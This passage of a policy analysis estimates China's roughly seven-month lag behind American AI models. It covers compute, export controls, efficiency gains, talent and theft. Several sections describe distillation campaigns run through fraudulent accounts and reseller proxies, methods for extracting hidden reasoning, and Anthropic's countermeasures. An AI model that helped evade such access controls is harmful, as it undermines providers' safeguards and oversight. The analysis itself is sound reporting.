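| Qwen3, reasoning version | July 2025 | China | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | US | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | China | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | China | 4.2 | 145.1 |
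| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | China | 24 | – |

Kimi K3 appears to have used about as much training compute as GPT-4 did 40 months earlier. Chinese training runs were evidently much smaller than American ones, but this reduced capability less than one might expect. Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as the version of Qwen3 released in the same month, and scored two points higher. GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4 and scored higher.

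### The lag that hardware alone would predict

A compute ratio can be converted into months if the leader's compute grows at a steady rate. Suppose that America has R times as much compute as China, and that its compute multiplies by g each year. America then had China's present amount this many months ago:

lag = 12 × ln R / ln g

The shares of 72 and 10 per cent give R = 7.2. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A steadily growing stock grows at the same rate as the additions to it, so g is also about 2.5. The lag is then 12 × 1.97 / 0.92, or about 26 months.

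A growth rate of 2.5-fold a year may be too low for the largest training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate the same compute ratio represents a shorter lag.

| Compute ratio | Lag at 2.5-fold growth | Lag at 4.1-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (leading laboratories, Parrack) | 16 months | 11 months |
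| 6 (all chips each country can use, ChinaTalk) | 23 months | 15 months |
| 7.2 (chips by location, Epoch AI) | 26 months | 17 months |
| 9 (national totals, Parrack) | 29 months | 19 months |

Every entry is longer than the measured lag of five to nine months. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a lag of seven months corresponds to a compute ratio of only 1.7.

The difference arises partly because no laboratory can use all of its country's chips. America's are divided among several competing developers and many other customers, so the ratio of 3.5 between leading laboratories is a better guide to the gap between their best models than the national totals are.

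The formula also accounts only for improvements in hardware. If better training methods doubled each year what a given chip could achieve, and laboratories in both countries learned of them at once, the effective growth rate would be 5 instead of 2.5. The ratio of 7.2 would then put China 15 months behind instead of 26, and the ratio of 3.5 would put it nine months behind, which is within the measured range. The doubling is only illustrative. Chinese laboratories also save compute by learning from American models, which the next section covers.

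### What the export controls have allowed

The first US export controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed down the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The US closed this loophole a year later by limiting arithmetic speed much more strictly. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but reads its memory quickly enough to run trained models well for users. ChinaTalk's estimates of what Chinese customers bought show that the first version of the rules achieved little.

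| Period | Strongest Nvidia chips on legal sale in China | Purchases in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 155,000 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 224,000 |

In the first year of export controls, Chinese companies legally bought two and a half times as much Nvidia compute as in the two years before.

The US government then changed its policy several times. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. In December the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for China. Since 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Department of Commerce,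 has considered applications for the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies still had to wait months before they could order the chip, and could then order it only for certain institutions and uses.

Meanwhile Chinese companies could get chips abroad. In May 2025 the administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. According to Quartz (2026), this left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences. BIS stated a year later that they did. But renting time on somebody else's chips generally remained legal, even if the company could not have bought those chips itself.

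A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. Data centres that already rent to them have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and stops chip factories from certifying that certain orders from Chinese designers are harmless. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems. It does not yet cover data centres in America, so a Chinese company could in principle move its work from Malaysia to Virginia.

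ChinaTalk's main estimate is that the rule will delay China by six months in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. Each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping roughly half of it. ChinaTalk expects the delay in capability to be shorter, and is unsure whether the Department of Commerce will enforce the rule at all.

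### Evidence that the controls hold China back

The clearest case is Moonshot, which rents its training compute, mostly abroad. It released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who said the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The same person thought that chips available in China could not make up the difference, and that Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027.

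Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six. That would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. China's lag would grow by less if another Chinese laboratory released a comparable model in the meantime. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites the consultant Paul Triolo's view that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do.

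Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, is also late. The company had planned to release it in November but instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model a quarter of that size. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation. The rental rule could push the release into 2027, but it can hardly explain the original delay because it took effect only in November. The reports on both companies rest on anonymous sources, and both companies would benefit from looser rules.

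The trouble Chinese laboratories take to use American chips also suggests that they could not do as well with Chinese ones. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because none had enough alone. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found traces of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia.

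### Evidence that they do not

DeepSeek's R1 reached the level of a four-month-old OpenAI model in January 2025. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor, V3, on H800s. The H800 was almost as good as the H100 for most purposes and was legal to buy until October 2023. R1 is often cited as an example of the controls' failure, and it is good evidence that the first controls were badly designed, but it is poor evidence about the stricter ones that followed.

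Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded from the release of Kimi K3, after almost four years of chip controls, that China can close a gap quickly. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has accused the model's developer, Moonshot, of using restricted Nvidia systems in Thailand. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips, it succeeded by getting round the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is more than all the foreign chips that Chinese companies had bought legally.

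Models trained entirely on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence. Z.ai and DeepSeek have both worked with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. But Z.ai probably can't yet train its flagship GLM models on Huawei's chips alone, since it would then have less to fear from a rule about overseas data centres. The best example so far is LongCat 2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham found this feasible given the model's size, its training data and the chips' memory. The run would have taken about 33 days. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, so domestic chips can support a large training run but have not yet produced a frontier model.

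The shrinking lag is also evidence that the controls are not the main cause of the gap. China's lag shrank from 14 months at its worst in 2024 to six or seven months in December 2026, even though Chinese customers' share of the world's AI compute has fallen in recent years. If compute had been the main obstacle, the lag should have grown.

### What nobody can observe

Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. China might have caught up completely by now. Chinese laboratories might also be no closer than they are, because they would have had less reason to learn to do more with fewer chips.

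Chip controls might account for roughly a third to a half of China's seven-month lag, if China would have had two to three times as much compute without them. At present growth, doubling China's compute would cut the lag predicted from hardware alone by nine months. That predicted lag is 26 months, and the measured lag is about a quarter of it. If the proportion stayed the same, doubling China's compute would shorten the measured lag by two or three months, and tripling it would shorten the lag by about four. The assumption of a constant proportion could easily be wrong.

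It is hard to know how many more chips China would have bought without export controls, but demand is clearly strong. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s into their own data centres in South-East Asia, about as much compute as China's entire rented pool, and BIS returned the applications without deciding them. Supply might still have limited China's purchases. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that chip production now limits the whole industry's expansion. In that case, more chips for China would have meant fewer for other buyers, probably including American laboratories, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would have fallen further than China's purchases alone suggest.

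The controls may also not have had their full effect yet. Chinese developers trained their 2024 and 2025 models partly on chips bought under earlier, looser rules, and Huawei built many of its chips with stockpiled foreign memory.

### Do controls help Huawei?

Critics often object that the controls give Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to build their own chips. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* reports that Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and forecasts that China's chip industry will become largely independent in 2027 or 2028. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chipmakers have already largely overcome the American restrictions.

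Epoch AI takes part of this argument seriously. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, which improved largely because leading AI developers kept finding faults in it. Controls that push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips could improve Huawei's software in the same way.

However, the objection works better against limits on selling chips, which send customers to Huawei, than against limits on selling the equipment and memory needed to make them, which restrict what Huawei can produce. Customers already wait up to six months for some large servers with Chinese chips, so for now more demand would mostly lengthen the wait. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former White House official Chris McGuire argued that Huawei's own plans showed its progress stalling, probably because it could not get beyond its current manufacturing process. Over several years, the money from extra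 customers may matter more. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is now expanding production of the memory Huawei most needs.

Ending the controls would not necessarily give the market back to Nvidia either, because the Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry whatever the US decides to sell. When the US allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese regulators banned purchases of it, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to IFP, another Washington think tank.

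Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. The stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then, and the deadline for licensing rented compute will have passed. If Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 still come out within a few months of their original dates and perform close to the frontier, it will be much harder to argue that limited access to American chips keeps China behind.

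## How do followers catch up with less hardware?

China's lag of about seven months is much shorter than its shortage of chips would suggest. This is partly because each level of capability requires less hardware every year, and partly because Chinese laboratories can learn from American ones.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Once one laboratory reaches a given level of capability, others find ways to reach it with less compute by improving the model's design, cleaning up the training data and writing better practice problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute required for a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper compares small and large versions of Meta's Llama models to see how much capability extra compute adds, then attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. Only three families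 of models had enough data, and the estimates for them range from no gain to 50-fold.

Other estimates are just as imprecise. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold, and much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the cost of running models, and finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

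The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post that measures something close to a follower's position. For each score on Artificial Analysis's index, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach that score. Between 2023 and 2025 this amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. The post's final estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which led one commenter to call the method unreliable, though the commenter still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year.

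These rates show how soon a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level. If the compute required falls by a factor e each year, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor g, the wait is

months = 12 × ln 10 / (ln e + ln g)

| Yearly efficiency gain (e) | Months, if the follower's compute stays fixed | Months, if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
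| 3 | 25 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 9 |
| 20 | 9 | 7 |
| 60 | 7 | 6 |

The growth rate of 2.5 is the previous section's figure for chips. Compute for the largest training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A follower whose compute grew that fast would wait about eight months at a sixfold efficiency gain.

A follower with a tenfold handicap in compute can stay within seven months of the leader only if efficiency improves about 20-fold a year. If the handicap is 3.5-fold, as Parrack estimates for the leading laboratories, a threefold gain is enough. People who disagree about how much China copies are often, without noticing, disagreeing about the size of the compute handicap.

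Efficiency gains that both countries share cannot bring the follower level, because the leader uses them too. They may even help the leader more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that modern methods were about eight times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs. Extrapolated to a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the paper takes as the compute budget for 2023, the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 352-fold efficiency gain by itself. The extrapolation is bold, but if it is even roughly right, a laboratory with few chips gains less from the same idea. To overtake the leader through efficiency, a follower would have to find a large improvement that the leader lacked and keep it secret, and Chinese laboratories publish many of theirs.

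### Knowing what works

Most of a laboratory's research compute goes into experiments, many of which fail. A follower can skip some of these experiments because the leader's products show which approaches succeed. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1, the first reasoning model, but several competitors had their own within months. Epoch AI gives another example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release.

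A visible success can also change what a company works on. According to a source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be developing self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared in 2022. The company had been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis as well.

Followers can buy some of the leader's know-how. Interconnects reports that American data companies sell Chinese laboratories "environments" for reinforcement learning, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. American laboratories may use some of the same ones. Published papers and open weights are free, but they help both sides. American laboratories can also read about DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning.

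Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so evidently other people's results don't replace their own experiments. A laboratory that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would use those months to improve. Imitation therefore leaves a follower at least one training run behind. It can help a laboratory overtake later with an idea of its own, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality.

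### What distillation transfers

A developer can also learn from a competitor's model by training on its output. In the original 2015 form of distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial developers do not release enough of these probabilities. Competitors instead collect finished answers and train their models to produce similar ones. Worked solutions are the most valuable because they show the student how to reach an answer.

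This works well for narrow skills. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The size of the student matters a good deal. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with students of different sizes:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
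|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled models tend to be weaker on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Some teacher models' answers make the student model worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, not the teacher's.

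A student model also learns little about subjects on which the teacher model refuses requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as an explanation for Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American hacking tests. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. The explanation is plausible but unproven. GLM-5.3 did better after training in Z.ai's own controlled environments, so a follower can apparently develop some of the missing skill itself.

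### The accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Mahmood's testimony to the committee. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over six weeks in the spring, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. By September Anthropic had counted 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months.

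The White House made the same complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published the most detailed official accusation of distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The companies reached American models partly through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request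 comes from. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how much the companies took but not of how much it improved their models. Some of the details also fit badly with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 had been on sale for a total of less than three weeks when Kimi K3 came out, so its answers can only have helped late in training.

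China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The companies have said less, and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusations in October.

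Chinese developers train on American models' answers, and some have published papers about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects were small compared with what Anthropic alleges. The disputes are about the fraudulent accounts, the scale of the practice, and how much difference it makes.

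### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it is one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert is closer to the second view. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would hardly have affected a major model. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together gained 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words), compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens of such data used for Olmo 3. That could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which Chinese laboratories have to do themselves. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it attributed the improvement entirely to more training in these later stages on the same base model. Lambert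 thought Z.ai stayed near the frontier more because it released finished models quickly than because of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that outputs from frontier models give reasoning a useful head start, but doubts that losing them would slow Chinese laboratories much.

The same fact about reinforcement learning also supports the opposing argument. American companies now use more than half of their compute for it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and a distiller gets some of the results for the price of a subscription. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by Hindustan Times, estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double.

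Khan's estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that distillation can save a follower several-fold in compute, but probably not tenfold. If it saves threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute performs as if it had almost a third. Assuming efficiency improves sixfold and compute grows 2.5-fold each year, distillation then cuts the follower's lag from ten months to five. This calculation uses the sixfold estimate because it excludes distilled models. The 20-fold estimate includes them, so using it would count the benefit of distillation twice. The evidence for a threefold saving is thin, though, and comes mostly from developers who distilled their own models with full access to them.

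ByteDance provides a rare real-world test of how much distillation helps followers. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade staff to distil other companies' models and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. AI Under Heaven notes a report that the ban was meant to avoid trouble with the White House, so Zhang may have had reasons to overstate how far it set ByteDance back.

The history of the gap suggests that distillation is not the main reason China keeps up. According to SCSP, China's deficit on Epoch AI's index grew from roughly three points in January 2025 to nine in November, even though the US agencies describe extensive distillation during that year. Too much else changed for this evidence to be conclusive. It seems reasonable to think that distillation saves China a few months, which is large relative to a seven-month lag, but that Chinese laboratories would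 remain serious competitors without it.

Distillation is a poor way to get ahead. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, Zhang told staff that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the frontier but that truly surpassing it would be difficult. Lambert cites an exception, Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than Claude Opus, the larger model from which Anthropic had distilled it. But Anthropic could distil from unfinished versions of Opus, while an outside developer has to wait for the release.

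### Talent

Talent is the channel most likely to put a follower ahead, because researchers can have new ideas. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work. Z.ai has close ties to Tsinghua University and recruits from it. In February, Lambert thought Chinese laboratories were only slightly more efficient than Western ones, but by August thought Z.ai was probably far more efficient.

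Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. A follower can benefit by hiring the leader's researchers, but the leader pays better. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, as Qian's figures showed.

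Researchers also need chips to test good ideas at scale. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, produced the Transformer, the scaling laws that describe how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models. Chinese researchers could still make the next such discovery.

### Theft

A follower that stole the weights of a leader's model would immediately match that model. It could run the model, study its hidden reasoning and continue training it. The advantage would fade as the leader released newer models, and the follower would still need chips to run many copies.

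The incidents on record fall well short of the theft of a model's weights. In 2026 a packaging error caused Anthropic to accidentally publish 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak exposed proprietary technology and plans, but not model weights. Security Management reported that in April the company investigated claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Such access lets someone use a model but does not give them its weights.

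Attempted theft seems to be common. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a CrowdStrike study that linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 per cent of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its percentage doesn't show how many succeeded. The idea that Chinese models owe their quality to stolen American weights remains conjecture, and a laboratory that had such weights would have less reason to run tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

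### Measures against copying

Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter measures against distillation would increase America's lead and so make a slowdown easier to accept. American companies have tried to prevent distillation by hiding their models' reasoning, policing accounts, restricting access and releasing models later.

Developers began hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning because it is good training material. In August researchers showed that simple methods could still extract it. In October Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new protections had cut the data that distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said that its safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1 per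 cent of legitimate requests.

The alleged 180 million messages in five months average 36 million a month. If messages fell in proportion to the harvested data, a 90 per cent cut would leave 3.6 million a month, more than the total Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February, while a 99 per cent cut would leave 360,000.

Distillers can also buy other customers' conversations with American models, a route that Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers much harder to block than direct attacks. Or they can use open-weight models, which are now good enough to serve as teachers, according to Lambert in *How distillation is used today*. This reduces the need for Claude or GPT.

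The US agencies recommend that companies share intelligence about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. But companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, as Toner (2026) told the Senate. Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses because it detects distillation, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's countermeasures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. After complaints about privacy, Anthropic withdrew hidden code that tracked the location of Claude Code's users, according to *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026).

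Restricting a model to selected customers, or releasing it late, is more effective while it lasts, because outsiders need access to a model to distil it. Anthropic at first gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. But the developer meanwhile gives up sales, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that even a permanent end to distillation would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. Losing distillation would hurt independent laboratories such as Moonshot more than large technology companies, which have data from their own products.

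There is little evidence that any of this has lengthened the lag. The best evidence is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which one anonymous source blamed partly on better American defences. Anthropic's figures measure what distillers took from Claude, not how good Chinese models are. At the beginning of December, ChinaTalk estimated the lag at six to seven months, which is no more than the average for 2023 to 2025, but Chinese laboratories had trained most of their current models before the October defences took effect.

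## How long can a lead last?

A country's lead can mean that it stays ahead while others also improve, or that no other country has yet reached a given level of capability. America's lead has lasted much longer in the first sense than in the second. In Epoch AI's September data, every model to top the index since 2023 is American. The table lists each model that has set a record since September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and the first Chinese model to score higher.

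| American model | Released | First Chinese model to beat it | Months until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3, reasoning version | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3, reasoning version | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
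| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | none by 1 September | more than 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | none by 1 September | more than 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | none by 1 September | more than 2.8 |

The ten leads that had ended lasted six and a half months on average. The first five and the last five had the same average, so Chinese developers were not matching American models any faster in 2026 than in 2025. The true average may be a little higher, because three other leads had not ended. However, the data contain no score for GLM-5.3, which came out in August and could have ended one of those three.

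Defenders of computer networks need to know how long a capability stays exclusive. Someone who worries about China overtaking America needs to know whether America will stay ahead. A country can stay ahead indefinitely if it keeps developing new capabilities, even if its rival matches each one six months later.

### The same lag at a higher speed

A seven-month lag means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 index points a year, the gap is about eight points. If both countries improved three times as fast, it would be about 24 points.

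| Progress in points per year | Seven months in points | How many times longer the leader's tasks could be |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 3 |
| 28 | 16 | 10 |
| 42 | 24 | 30 |

The last column uses Epoch's rough conversion of five points to a doubling in task length. This conversion may not hold at such speeds, but it illustrates how the lag could stay at seven months while the practical difference between the two countries' models grew tenfold.

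The lag might not stay at seven months, though. If the follower remained eight points behind while progress tripled, the lag would shrink to a little over two months. The change depends on why the follower is behind. A laboratory that needs three months to train its own version of a competitor's model falls behind by more points in that time when the competitor moves faster. A shortage of compute sets the follower back by roughly the same number of points whatever the speed, so it adds fewer months to the lag when better methods make everyone faster. Suppose that three of the seven months come from training time and four from lack of compute. If progress tripled for both sides, the lag would fall to a little over four months, but the difference would still grow from eight points to 15.

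The measured lag is even less informative if only the leader speeds up, for example from 14 points a year to 28, while the follower continues at 14.

| Months since the leader sped up | Difference in points | Lag, looking back | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| 12 | 22 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 24 | 36 | 15.5 | 31 |

The look-back lag does not change for the first seven months, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached before it sped up. Anyone watching only that figure would miss the acceleration, even though the follower would already need twice as long to catch up.

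### Whether AI research makes leads compound

AI systems that do AI research could speed up one side's progress more than the other's. A laboratory with better models can have them write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Its next models then arrive sooner and are better at research, which speeds up work on the models after that. AI developers call this recursive self-improvement. A laboratory with more compute can also run more copies of its models as researchers and give them more experiments. On this argument, a small lead today could become insurmountable.

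Better models would not lengthen the lag by themselves. If a laboratory's speed depended only on how good its own models were, the follower would speed up just as the leader had on reaching each level. The lag in months would therefore stay the same, although the difference in points would grow while both accelerated.

The lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to pass through each level, which could happen if the follower has less compute. As described earlier, Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart at equal model quality. If nothing offset this, progress that took America 12 months would take China about 23, and a seven-month lag would become 18 months. China also had less compute during the past three years, yet the lag did not grow like this, so copying and methods that need less compute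 must have made up for most of the disadvantage. Anyone who argues that leads compound therefore needs to explain why copying and these methods would stop making up for it.

A lead could last longer if the leader's methods stopped spreading. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that commercial pressure was making companies keep research private (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Anthropic has withheld the details of how AI speeds up its research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

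Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads do not last because capabilities spread within months, and that countries therefore gain little by giving up safety rules for speed. Abiri's main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Stanford's figure for March 2026 was 2.7 per cent, so the gap had not narrowed further a year later. Such percentages are a poor measure of the gap, but the six-month leads in Epoch's data support Abiri's claim that single capabilities spread within months. Epoch's data do not show that the follower would catch up permanently, or that capabilities would keep spreading at the same rate if the leader's research accelerated.

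Another objection is that AI cannot speed up all parts of research equally. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding takes up half of research work and AI makes it eight times faster, research as a whole becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding could only double the overall speed. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and reached a higher estimate, that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that if the non-coding half of the work were a strict limit,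 it would make no sense to produce more than twice as much code. Either the limit is looser, or much of the extra code is of little use.

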